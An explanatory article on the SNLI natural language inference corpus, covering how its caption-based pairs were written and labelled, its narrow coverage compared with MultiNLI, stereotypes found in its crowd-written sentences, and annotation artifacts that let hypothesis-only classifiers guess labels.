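# Out-of-domain generalisation of models trained on the SNLI corpus, and the limits of narrow crowd-written data

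## Natural language inference and what out-of-domain tests measure

In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes one sentence, the premise, as given and judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true. It picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment. Researchers use it to test language understanding because the right answer can depend on almost anything a sentence expresses, including quantity, time, belief and who did what to whom, while the output is only a choice among a few labels.

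The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, was the first collection of sentence pairs large enough to make neural networks competitive at natural language inference. Models trained on it label about nine in ten of its test pairs correctly but often do far worse on other text. They have a problem with out-of-domain generalisation, meaning performance on data that differs in kind from the training data.

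### The labels and the standard behind them

The Stanford NLP Group's official page for the dataset, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, shows sample pairs with the judgments of five crowd workers. Here is one pair for each label.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Votes for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment | 5 of 5 |
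| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | neutral | 4 of 5 |
| A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping | contradiction | 5 of 5 |

A label with at least three of the five votes becomes the gold label, the answer researchers score a system against. One worker labelled the example of the smiling men as entailment, although neither laughter nor cats appear in the premise.

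The standard is what a person would ordinarily infer, which is looser than logical proof. A man could logically inspect a uniform in his sleep, and the two sentences could be about different men, yet all five workers called the pair a contradiction. This standard goes back to the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that a European research network, PASCAL, began in 2005. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini count a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it from the text, which includes very probable inferences. One of their texts describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers concede that he might in theory have died of his wounds in 1994, but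 they mark the pair as true. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, set the threshold at "most likely true" and let annotators assume common knowledge, for instance that a country's capital lies inside that country.

People applying such a standard disagree fairly often. In the first challenge, two annotators gave the same answer on roughly 80% of pairs. The organisers discarded the rest and about another 13% that looked controversial, leaving 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing.

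### The datasets and the models

Collections of that size suited systems with hand-built rules but were too small for neural networks, which have to set very large numbers of weights from examples. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, the 2015 paper that introduced SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues counted fewer than a thousand examples in each RTE set. The next larger dataset, SICK, had 4,500 training pairs, and its partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, with hypotheses that crowd workers wrote in response to photo captions. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) credited the size of the corpus with making more complex inference models feasible to train.

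Research on how SNLI-trained models generalise repeatedly uses six other datasets. The RTE sets pair text, mainly from news, with hypotheses that trained annotators selected or wrote. SICK, from *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014), has about 10,000 pairs that are rich in grammatical and word-meaning phenomena and leave out names and idioms. MultiNLI, from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), has 433,000 pairs, collected by repeating the SNLI procedure on ten genres of written and spoken American English. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 claims and marked each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, contains hypotheses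 that people wrote to make strong models fail. HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), has 30,000 pairs generated from templates to detect models that treat shared words or phrases as proof of entailment.

The models in these experiments fall into four families. Word-counting classifiers give each word, short phrase or combination of words across the two sentences a weight for each label, then add up the weights. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time, updating a summary of the words so far. ESIM, the best-known of them in this literature, does this in both directions and compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. Encoder models such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa learn first from large amounts of general text (pretraining) and then from labelled NLI pairs (fine-tuning). Large language models generate text, so they can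 answer an NLI question in a prompt without further training, with or without a few worked examples. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates such models on SNLI and MultiNLI.

The Stanford NLP Group lists published scores on SNLI's own test set that range from 78.2% for a word-counting classifier in 2015 to 93.1% for a system built on RoBERTa in 2021. An individual crowd worker's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, but that figure is slightly inflated because each worker's vote helped decide the gold label.

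### Why a test set from the same collection is not enough

Researchers train a model on one part of a dataset, the training set, and score it on another, the test set, which they keep out of training. The usual score is accuracy, the share of pairs labelled correctly. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for adjusting settings and 10,000 test pairs. Each original caption appears in only one of the three parts, so a model cannot raise its test accuracy by memorising training captions.

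That precaution removes repeated sentences, but the test captions still come from the same photo collection as the training captions, and the same pool of workers wrote hypotheses for both under the same instructions. When Bowman and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on only 100 pairs, one of its strongest signs of entailment was "playing" in the premise together with "outside" in the hypothesis, because most of the photos show outdoor scenes. That weight would be nearly useless on a novel or a court report, but SNLI's test set cannot reveal the problem because most of its scenes are outdoors too.

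Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades the only common requirement was that training and test data differ, and that researchers usually met it by splitting one collection at random. They conclude that high scores on such splits do not imply that a model performs well in a wide range of other situations. McCoy and colleagues explain that if a shallow rule often produces correct outputs, the training procedure does little to make a model learn anything more general.

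An in-domain test uses held-out pairs from the training dataset, and an out-of-domain test uses pairs from a different dataset or kind of text. MultiNLI includes a test that falls between the two. Its training data covers five of its ten genres. The "matched" test set covers the same five, and the "mismatched" set covers the others, which include face-to-face conversation and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Both sets come from the same data-collection project, with instructions that vary only slightly by genre, so comparing results on them mostly shows the effect of the kind of text.

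Hupkes and colleagues distinguish between different motives for out-of-domain tests. Some researchers want to know where people could safely use a model, and for that the score on the new text is enough. Others test whether the model learned the intended task at all, and treat a failure as proof that it relied on superficial patterns. To draw that conclusion from a low score, they need some assurance that the new dataset poses the same task.

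### Three things that can change

Write *x* for a premise and hypothesis together and *y* for the label. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution, which factors as

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*).

The first factor describes which pairs occur and how often, and the second describes which label a given pair receives. Hupkes and colleagues use this division to classify shifts between training and test data, and it covers two of the changes that matter for SNLI.

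Changing the kind of text changes *p*(*x*). Photo captions describe visible scenes in short sentences, whereas government reports and fiction often discuss obligations, beliefs and past events. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs such as "should" in fewer than 1% of SNLI pairs and in 28% of MultiNLI pairs. A model trained on captions therefore has almost no chance to learn how such words affect an inference.

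A change in what the labels mean alters *p*(*y* | *x*), so the same pair can have a different correct answer. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" paired with a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer. Many readers would call that a contradiction, but under the FEVER guidelines the correct label is "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships. Bowman and colleagues point out that "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, and they tied every SNLI pair to a single photo scene largely to ensure that reading. A model that applies this convention to a dataset without it will be marked wrong for answers that would be correct in SNLI. Bowman and colleagues suspected that similar differences in how annotators approached the task explained why their SNLI-trained network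 scored only 46.7% on SICK.

Accidental clues to the label can change while the meaning of every label stays fixed. Let *c* be some surface feature of a pair, such as a negation. How well *c* predicts the label is

*p*(*y* | *c*) = Σ *p*(*x* | *c*) · *p*(*y* | *x*), summed over all pairs *x* that contain *c*.

The accuracy of a rule that labels every pair containing a negation as a contradiction depends on which such pairs the writers happened to produce. In MultiNLI's development set, 48% of the pairs containing a negation are contradictions, against about a third of pairs overall, so the rule gets 48% of them right. Williams and colleagues note a similar tendency in SNLI. If negations were spread evenly over the three labels, the rule would get 33% right, even though the correct label for any given pair would be the same.

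A change of clues is formally a special case of a change in *p*(*x*), but it is worth separating from a change of genre because training on more genres may not fix it. MultiNLI covers ten genres, yet McCoy and colleagues found that its pairs favouring the shallow rules they tested far outnumbered the pairs that break them. They conjecture that any crowd-written NLI dataset would have the same imbalance.

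Few tests vary only one of these factors. Moving from SNLI to MultiNLI mainly changes the text. HANS mainly changes the clues, though its template sentences are also unlike captions. FEVER differs from SNLI in the text, the label definitions and how people wrote the claims, so a low score there could have several explanations.

### What guessing would score

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. With three equally common labels, random guessing gets about 33%. Always choosing the most frequent label gets 34.3% on SNLI, 36.5% on MultiNLI's matched test set and 35.6% on its mismatched one. The early RTE sets and HANS have two labels, entailment and non-entailment, in equal or nearly equal numbers, so guessing gets about 50%.

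Scores on the two scales are therefore not comparable. An accuracy of 60% is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score when there are three labels, but only 20% when there are two. Rescaling does not fully solve the problem, because confusing neutral with contradiction does not count as an error on a two-label test.

Converting a three-label dataset to two labels causes a further problem, because neutral and contradiction merge into one large class. Bowman and colleagues did this to run an older system on SNLI, SICK and the third RTE set (RTE-3). The system counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and they trained it separately on each dataset. The table shows its accuracy beside the score for always answering "not entailment". The RTE-3 baseline comes from Giampiccolo and colleagues' label counts.

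| Dataset, two labels | Edit-distance system | Always "not entailment" | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.9% | 66% | +6 |
| SICK | 65.4% | 71% | −6 |
| RTE-3 | 61.9% | 51% | +11 |

The system's raw accuracy is highest on SNLI and lowest on RTE-3. Relative to a trivial baseline that ignores the sentences, however, its best result is on RTE-3, and it scores below that baseline on SICK.

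HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a three-label model's output needs converting. McCoy and colleagues take the model's highest-scoring label and count both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment". A model that picks among its three labels at random then answers "non-entailment" two times in three, but it still scores 50% because the two classes in HANS are equally large.

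The size of a test set also limits what a score can show. On the 800 test pairs of the first RTE challenge, a system had to score above 53.5% to beat chance at the 5% significance level, and several entries fell short. With SNLI's 10,000 test pairs, the margin needed over chance is about one point.

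## How SNLI was written and what language it covers

Nearly every premise in SNLI is a crowd worker's description of a photograph. Workers later wrote every hypothesis from such a description, without seeing the photograph. The choice of photos, the rules for describing them and the instructions to the hypothesis writers narrowed the language a model can learn from the corpus.

### The photo captions

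The premises come from Flickr30k, a collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr with five captions each. Young, Lai and colleagues report 158,915 captions for 31,783 images in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*. They built the collection by extending Flickr8k, an older set of about 8,000 photos, mainly with pictures of people in everyday activities and events.

Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013, *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*) built the older collection from photos in six Flickr groups, including "Dogs in Action", "Outdoor Activities" and a group for children in action. They selected pictures by hand that showed people or animals, mostly dogs, doing something. Few of the photos include famous people or places.

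Hodosh and colleagues wanted to train systems that match images with sentences, for instance to search for pictures. Flickr users' own captions are poor material for this because people usually write a caption for someone who can already see the photo, so they add what it does not show, such as a name, a place or the occasion. Hodosh and colleagues checked 100 captions from a large set that other researchers had gathered from Flickr, and 67 gave information that nobody could get from the image. They therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write new captions. The workers lived in the United States, had passed a short spelling and grammar test, and did not know where or when the photo was taken.

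The guidelines, which Hodosh and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, specified one concise sentence of under 100 characters about the activities, people, animals and objects in the picture. "The dog is wearing a red sombrero" was rated very good, and "The dog is angry because he is hungry" was rated bad because it is speculation. These rules suit image search, but they discourage sentences about feelings and reasons, which a general test of inference in English would need. Such a test would also need names, dates and earlier events, which a worker can hardly supply from the picture alone.

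A small part of SNLI, about 4,000 training pairs, comes from a pilot study that used descriptions from Visual Genome, a different image collection.

### From one caption to three hypotheses

Bowman and colleagues also recruited about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a Flickr30k caption without its photo and had to write three alternative captions for the photo, using only the original caption and general knowledge. The instructions illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

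| What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| A definitely true description of the photo | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| A description that might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| A definitely false description | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

The first example generalises the caption, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. The puppies and the stick fit the caption but do not follow from it. The sentence about the couch is false because, as the instructions explain, the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. Some workers stayed close to these examples. For a caption about a white dog jumping to catch a toy, one wrote "An animal is jumping to catch an object."

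The page had a text field for each of the three sentences, and the field determined the label. Workers wrote sentences to fit given labels, whereas in most annotation projects people choose labels for existing sentences. Having workers write a sentence for each label kept the three labels almost perfectly balanced. It also meant that any habits people have when writing something false, or something merely possible, could end up in the data and correlate with the label.

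Each completed task produced three pairs, so the corpus took roughly 190,000 tasks. Flickr30k has fewer captions than that, so some captions must have appeared in more than one task. The average worker wrote about 230 hypotheses.

Bowman and colleagues tried to stop workers from falling into routines. On a page of frequently asked questions, they told workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, the slides for a talk by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, mentions about ten updates to that page to discourage overly regular sentences. It also mentions that the team threw out about 100 pairs, some because the English was uninterpretable and some because the original caption was useless, for example a complaint that the image had not loaded.

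There was no minimum length, and workers wrote briefly. Premises average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses 8.3. Hypotheses are most often seven tokens long, and only about 3% have more than 15. Bowman and colleagues observed that workers kept hypotheses as short as they could while still making the judgment clear. An automatic parser analysed 74% of the premises and 88.9% of the hypotheses as complete sentences. Many of the others are noun phrases typical of picture captions.

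### One photo instead of one event

Using captions also solved a problem in earlier datasets, where two careful annotators could label the same pair of sentences differently without either making a mistake. In the earlier example of a boat sinking in the Pacific or the Atlantic, the pair is a contradiction if there was one boat and neutral if there were two, and neither sentence specifies which.

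A fixed rule would restore agreement, but Bowman and colleagues found that both obvious rules have odd consequences. If annotators always assume two separate events, ordinary sentences almost never contradict each other, and only sweeping claims about everything or everyone can. If they always assume a single event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no event is both an appointment and a lunch. The same problem arises with people and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

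Bowman and colleagues solved this by asking about a photo. Their slides reword the awkward example as two captions, one of Ginsburg being appointed to the court and one of a man eating a sandwich for lunch. Nobody would expect one picture to fit both, so "contradiction" becomes the natural answer. It is also the natural answer for the boats, since a picture of a boat sinking in the Pacific is not a picture of one sinking in the Atlantic. Workers only had to imagine a picture and decide whether the new sentence could describe it, without needing a theory of when two sentences refer to the same thing.

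A contradiction in SNLI is a sentence that could not describe the same photo, so many pairs with this label would be compatible in other kinds of text. One caption in the corpus describes a man selling donuts to a customer at an exhibition, and the hypothesis "A woman drinks her coffee in a small cafe" is labelled a contradiction. In a newspaper article or a novel, one sentence could easily follow the other.

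Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the device has limits. A worker given "A dog is lying in the grass" could reasonably guess, from how people take and describe photos, that the dog is the most prominent thing in the picture and very probably the only dog, and write a false caption about that dog. The original caption guarantees neither assumption, since a photo can contain more than one dog.

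Captions were also practical to use, since about 160,000 already existed under a licence that allowed reuse. They were more literal than the captions people write for their own photos, so workers could picture the scene without seeing the image. Bowman and colleagues left the images out because they wanted each label to be recoverable from the text alone. Captions also gave the project's thousands of untrained writers a rule they could apply without an explanation of reference, which was a strong reason to choose them.

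### Checking the labels

To measure how well the rule worked, Bowman and colleagues had workers relabel about 57,000 pairs, roughly 10% of the corpus, including all of the development and test sets. Four people judged each pair without knowing what its writer had intended, which gave each pair five votes, counting the writer's own label. Early on, the team found some workers guessing at random, so it deleted their answers and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers.

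All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the pairs, and 2.0% had no majority for any label. In another 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the one the writer had intended. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was weakest on neutral pairs at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. This is unsurprising, since a neutral hypothesis must be neither entailed nor contradicted, and people differ on when something very likely becomes certain.

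About 93% of the training pairs went through no such check and carry only the label their writer was aiming for. If those pairs resemble the relabelled ones, the writer's label would lack majority support in about one in eleven. Models can still learn from data with some wrong labels, but the 10,000 test pairs are labelled much more carefully than the half million training pairs.

MultiNLI later reached almost the same level of agreement without using captions, with 58.2% of relabelled pairs unanimous and 1.8% lacking a majority. Williams and colleagues had seen no reason to assume that instructions built around concrete images would work for abstract writing such as government documents, and they settled on their wording after some trial and error and discussions with their annotators. They were surprised that deciding whether two sentences refer to the same thing, as in the boat example,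 had not been a bigger obstacle. So people can label pairs from abstract text about as consistently as pairs from captions, provided that someone puts effort into the instructions. However, Williams and colleagues could build on SNLI's example, including its page of frequently asked questions, while Bowman and colleagues had no such model.

### What the corpus could represent

Consistent labels do not guarantee that the pairs cover the language a researcher cares about. In *Representativeness in Corpus Design*, the linguist Douglas Biber treats a sample as representative of a population, such as a language or part of one, to the extent that it covers the population's full range of variability. Biber observes that researchers typically worry most about the size of a corpus. Books on sampling theory put size after the decisions about exactly which population the sample should represent and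 how to draw from it.

SNLI is very large for its field, but its 570,000 sentence pairs are based on about 32,000 photographs, or roughly 18 pairs per photograph. Collecting another 18 pairs for each photograph would have doubled the corpus and added many new wordings, but hardly any new kinds of situation.

Bowman and colleagues wanted to promote natural language inference as a way to evaluate "domain-general" methods of representing meaning, which work on any kind of text. This goal implicitly covers a broad range of English, which SNLI cannot represent. They acknowledge in their slides that the data contain only the aspects of meaning that can come up in descriptions of scenes, a limitation they call hard to avoid.

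SNLI is a good sample of short, literal descriptions of Flickr photos showing people and dogs in action, each paired with an even shorter sentence that a paid worker wrote to order. A score of 90% on the test set is good evidence of how a model will perform on more pairs like these. SNLI does not represent photo captions in general. The captions people write for their own pictures are full of names, occasions and private jokes, and Flickr30k exists because those captions were unsuitable.

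It is hard to say what natural population the sentence pairs could represent. Readers draw inferences all the time, but ordinary text does not come in pairs of sentences, a third of them contradictory. MultiNLI has the same difficulty. Its ten sources should roughly cover the range of American English, but they supply only the premises. For MultiNLI, 387 crowd workers wrote all the hypotheses on request, as other crowd workers had done for SNLI.

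### Words that are rare in captions

Williams and colleagues measured how much the two corpora differ by counting the pairs in each development set that contain certain kinds of words. They identified some kinds using an automatic parser's grammatical tags and others using hand-chosen word lists.

| Feature | Examples | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | should, might | under 1% | 28% |
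| Belief verbs | know, believe, think | under 1% | 19% |
| Discourse markers | however, despite, thus | under 1% | 14% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | taller, best | 3% | 17% |
| Negation | not, never | 5% | 31% |
| Question words | who, which, when | 5% | 30% |
| Time terms | then, today, names of months | 19% | 36% |
| Quantifiers | all, many, few, some | 33% | 63% |
| Pronouns | she, it, they | 34% | 68% |

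Part of the difference is due to length. MultiNLI premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain any given word. As a rough estimate, if SNLI pairs were twice as long, with the same rate of each feature per word, about 56% would contain pronouns, which would close most of the gap with MultiNLI. This assumes that the two halves of each doubled pair are independent. Modal verbs would still appear in fewer than 2%. Length might therefore explain much of the difference in pronouns and quantifiers, but it cannot account for the near absence of modals, belief verbs and discourse markers.

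The limits of photos help explain these gaps. A photo shows only what is visible at one moment, so it cannot show that someone ought to leave, or that a claim is true despite an earlier objection. Caption writers also have little reason to mention what is absent. When they do use a negation, it is often because something they expected is missing. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (Van Miltenburg, 2016) gives the example of a little boy eating pie "without utensils", a description that makes sense only if the writer expects people to eat pie with a fork.

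The hypothesis writers were freer. They could have written that a man in the caption believed it would rain, which would have been a correct answer under "might be true". But the instructions asked for another caption, and the counts, which cover both sentences of each pair, show that workers almost always wrote captions.

Rare features also have little influence on a model's score. If modal verbs are as rare in SNLI's test set as in its development set, a model that got every pair with a modal verb wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Researchers comparing two systems' SNLI scores could not tell whether only one of them handled "must" and "might" correctly.

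### Inferences that captions seldom require

One SNLI premise describes a long-haired white dog jumping to catch a red and green toy. To work out what follows from it, readers mostly need to know basic facts about categories and properties (a dog is an animal, a toy is an object, something white is not black) and which actions exclude each other, since a dog in mid-jump is not asleep. Captions also require some subtler inferences. For example, a dog that jumps *to catch* a toy does not necessarily catch it. But captions describe visible events in the present, and a reader can draw most of the inferences by picturing the scene.

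The fiction in MultiNLI includes the sentence "The Old One always comforted Ca'daan, except today." This implies that the Old One did not comfort Ca'daan today and that the two had met before. A reader has to understand that "always" covers a series of past occasions and that "except" removes one of them. No single picture could show this, because the sentence describes a habit and a break with it. The crowd worker's neutral hypothesis was that Ca'daan knew the Old One very well. To judge it, a reader has to consider what repeated comfort implies about a relationship and whether that makes the hypothesis certain.

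The 9/11 Commission report, another MultiNLI source, contains the sentence "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11". The word "third" implies that the controller had already received two transmissions. The reader also needs to recognise that American 11 is an aircraft. This sentence also depends on the order of events, and a photo of the controller at 8:34 would look the same whether the transmission was the first or the third.

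However, a pair can leave much of what its premise offers untested. The hypothesis a worker wrote for this sentence drops the time, replaces "received" with "got" and otherwise repeats it. All the annotators labelled it an entailment, and a model could do the same by matching words, without using what "third" implies. Other MultiNLI pairs draw more on the content of their premises. One from the government genre pairs a phrase about 8 million in relief for emergency housing with the hypothesis that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". To label this neutral, a reader has to see that the amount alone does not show whether it was sufficient. The word counts in the table therefore measure how often a kind of expression occurs, which is only an upper limit on how often the label depends on it.

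### Stereotypes in the captions and the hypotheses

Because the captions leave so much out, both groups of writers filled gaps with what they expected to be true. Hodosh and colleagues believed their procedure had produced captions containing only information visible in the image. Van Miltenburg disputes this with examples from Flickr30k. One photo shows a blonde woman and a bald man with crossed arms, looking at each other indoors. Only one of its five captions describes just what is visible. In the others, a boss scolds or criticises a worker, a manager talks to an employee about job performance, or colleagues discuss work. The captions that mention a boss cast the woman as the subordinate.

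Van Miltenburg inspected part of the collection and sorted such guesses into six kinds by subject: activity, event, ethnicity, goal, relationship and occupation. Caption writers described adults near children as their parents, and people who looked Asian as Chinese or Japanese. The paper gives no figure for how common these guesses are, so most captions may be as literal as Hodosh and colleagues intended.

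Van Miltenburg examined the 697 photos with the word "baby" in a caption, of which 504 showed white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. Writers mentioned ethnicity for 5 of the white babies (about 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the Black babies (11%), which suggests that they treated white as the default and remarked on other ethnicities. The Asian and Black percentages rest on only seven photos, and in some of the Asian cases the caption described the mother, not the baby.

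A hypothesis writer who received a caption about a manager and an employee could not check it against the photo, so they had to take it as true. Their own guesses therefore built on a guess by the caption writer. This does not make the label wrong, because the label depends only on the two sentences.

Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, studied what the hypothesis writers added. They argued that asking people for inferences from very little context encourages stereotypes. Since these writers never saw the photos, any detail in a hypothesis that is missing from the caption must have come from the writer. To find systematic additions, Rudinger and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word *a* in the premise and a word *b* in the hypothesis:

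PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*) ) ].

The fraction is the ratio of how often the two words occur together to how often they would if they were chosen independently. A pair that occurs four times as often as chance predicts has a PMI of log 4, and an unrelated pair has a PMI of 0. For words describing people, such as "woman" or "Asian", the researchers listed the hypothesis words with the highest PMI and tested whether each association was statistically significant, correcting for the large number of tests.

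Many of the top words are harmless synonyms, such as "dad" for "father". Others follow stereotypes. "Hairdresser" is significantly associated with "woman". Among neutral hypotheses, "women" is associated with "gossip", "husbands" and "bridesmaids", and "men" with "engineers" and "thieves". The list for "Asian man" includes "rice", "shrimp" and "cooks". PMI gives high scores to rare words that happen to co-occur with a term, which is why the misspelling "wemon" ranks among the top words for "women". The lists show which associations exist, but not how much of the corpus they affect.

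Rudinger and colleagues also quote offensive pairs. One worker, asked for a sentence that might be true of a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, wrote that they were terrorists. The researchers found fewer stereotypes for race and nationality than for gender, but warn that this may be because gender is easier to see in photos or because the other groups appear too seldom to measure. Some of the racial associations come from how workers wrote false sentences rather than stereotyping. When a caption gave a person's ethnicity, workers often just changed it to another one, so "white" in the premise tends to appear with "black" in the hypothesis.

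The gender stereotypes looked strongest under the neutral label. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this is because "might be true" leaves a writer the most freedom. Someone asked for a possible fact about a woman, with only one sentence to go on, writes down the first thing that comes to mind. The effect on a trained model is less clear, because the researchers analysed the text and did not train any models on it. A neutral label means that the premise does not determine whether the statement is true, so a model that learned the label correctly would learn that being a woman does not determine whether someone is a hairdresser. The researchers worry about systems that go further and treat every neutral statement as equally likely to be true or false, including the statement that a group of Muslim worshippers are terrorists.

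## Clues to the answer that crowd workers leave

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses knew which label each sentence was meant to have, and their wording often reveals it. A classifier given only the hypotheses can label about two thirds of the test pairs correctly.

### Guessing the label without the premise

It ought to be impossible to choose the label for a hypothesis without knowing the premise. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The sentence follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool and contradicts one about two women swimming there. Tsuchiya calls it neutral if the premise is about two girls playing basketball, although SNLI treats both sentences as describing the same photo, so that pair would more likely be a contradiction.

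The hypothesis-only test checks whether the hypotheses across a whole dataset contain clues to their labels. Researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels without the premises, then score it on the test hypotheses. If SNLI's hypotheses alone held no information about the labels, the classifier could do no better than 34.3%, the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent label.

Three groups ran this test at about the same time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and two-word sequences. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched genres of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most frequent label scores about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and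 colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network that scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, a simple text classifier that treats each word as separate evidence for a label. It scored 63.3% on SNLI and correctly identified 68% of the entailments, 61% of the neutral pairs and 61% of the contradictions, so there are clues to all three labels.

Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artifacts because they come from the way people produced the data. Poliak and colleagues provided evidence for this by running the same test on ten datasets, including two that describe everyday scenes like those in SNLI, Multiple Premise Entailment and SICK. The hypotheses in Multiple Premise Entailment are simplified Flickr30k captions, and researchers derived the sentences in SICK from existing ones by rule. Nobody wrote sentences to fit a label for either dataset,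 and on both the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most frequent label.

The small size of both datasets, about 10,000 pairs each, weakens this comparison. Tsuchiya's classifier was trained on 4,500 SICK pairs and labelled all but eight of the 4,927 test pairs "neutral", so it may have had too few examples to learn the clues. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found negation highly predictive of the label in SICK too.

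### The habits behind the clues

*HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) counts how often particular words and phrases occur with each label in SNLI's training hypotheses. An uninformative word would occur with each label about a third of the time.

| Label | Strong clues, with the share of their uses that have this label |
|---|---|
| entailment | outdoors (79%), instrument (74%), animal (69%) |
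| neutral | tall human (99.7%), vacation (91%), winning (90%), favorite (89%) |
| contradiction | Nobody (99.7%), cats (93%), naked (89%), tv (88%) |

Each row reflects a quick way to complete the task. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Some only deleted words. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

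To write a neutral hypothesis, a sentence that might be true, workers added something the caption leaves open, such as a purpose, a cause, an adjective or a superlative. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while she talks to two men on a loading dock. The neutral hypothesis adds that she is selling them "to help provide for her family". "Tall human" combines two of the workers' habits, since "human" makes the person vaguer and "tall" adds an unsupported detail. The phrase is so unusual that a few prolific workers may have written most of the examples that contain it.

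Workers could write a false sentence in several ways. One was to negate the caption, for instance by making "nobody" the subject. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, quote the hypothesis "nobody is singing", written for a caption about a man singing with a choir. Another was to say that the person was asleep. Poliak and colleagues point out that Flickr captions mostly describe people doing things that a sleeping person is not doing. Saying that someone is asleep therefore contradicts almost any caption, and the worker need not think about the details. Cats are probably common in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs.

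Length is also a clue. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of nine tokens, whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. This fits the habits above, since adding a purpose lengthens a sentence and removing details shortens it.

Gururangan and colleagues trace some of the workers' habits to an example about dogs in their instructions. The example mentioned "animals outdoors", a purpose ("to catch a stick") and pets "sitting on a couch", and all three became patterns in the corpus. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 8,039 uses of "is sitting" in SNLI's training hypotheses, 59% of them in contradictions.

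The example may have primed the workers, but nobody collected a version of SNLI with a different example to test this. "Outdoors" would probably have been popular anyway, because so many of the photos show outdoor scenes. The example also cannot explain "nobody", "sleeping" or "cat", which do not appear in it. In MultiNLI, where the premises are not captions, the strongest clues are more general words, such as "some" and "sometimes" for entailment, "because" for neutral, and "never" and "nothing" for contradiction. MultiNLI's workers were also vague, added reasons and negated, but the words specific to photos did not carry over.

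### How strongly one word predicts a label

To rank the clues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, the measure that Rudinger and colleagues had applied to pairs of words. For a word *w* in the hypothesis and a label *l*, it simplifies to

PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [ *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ].

This compares how common the label is among hypotheses containing the word with how common it is overall.

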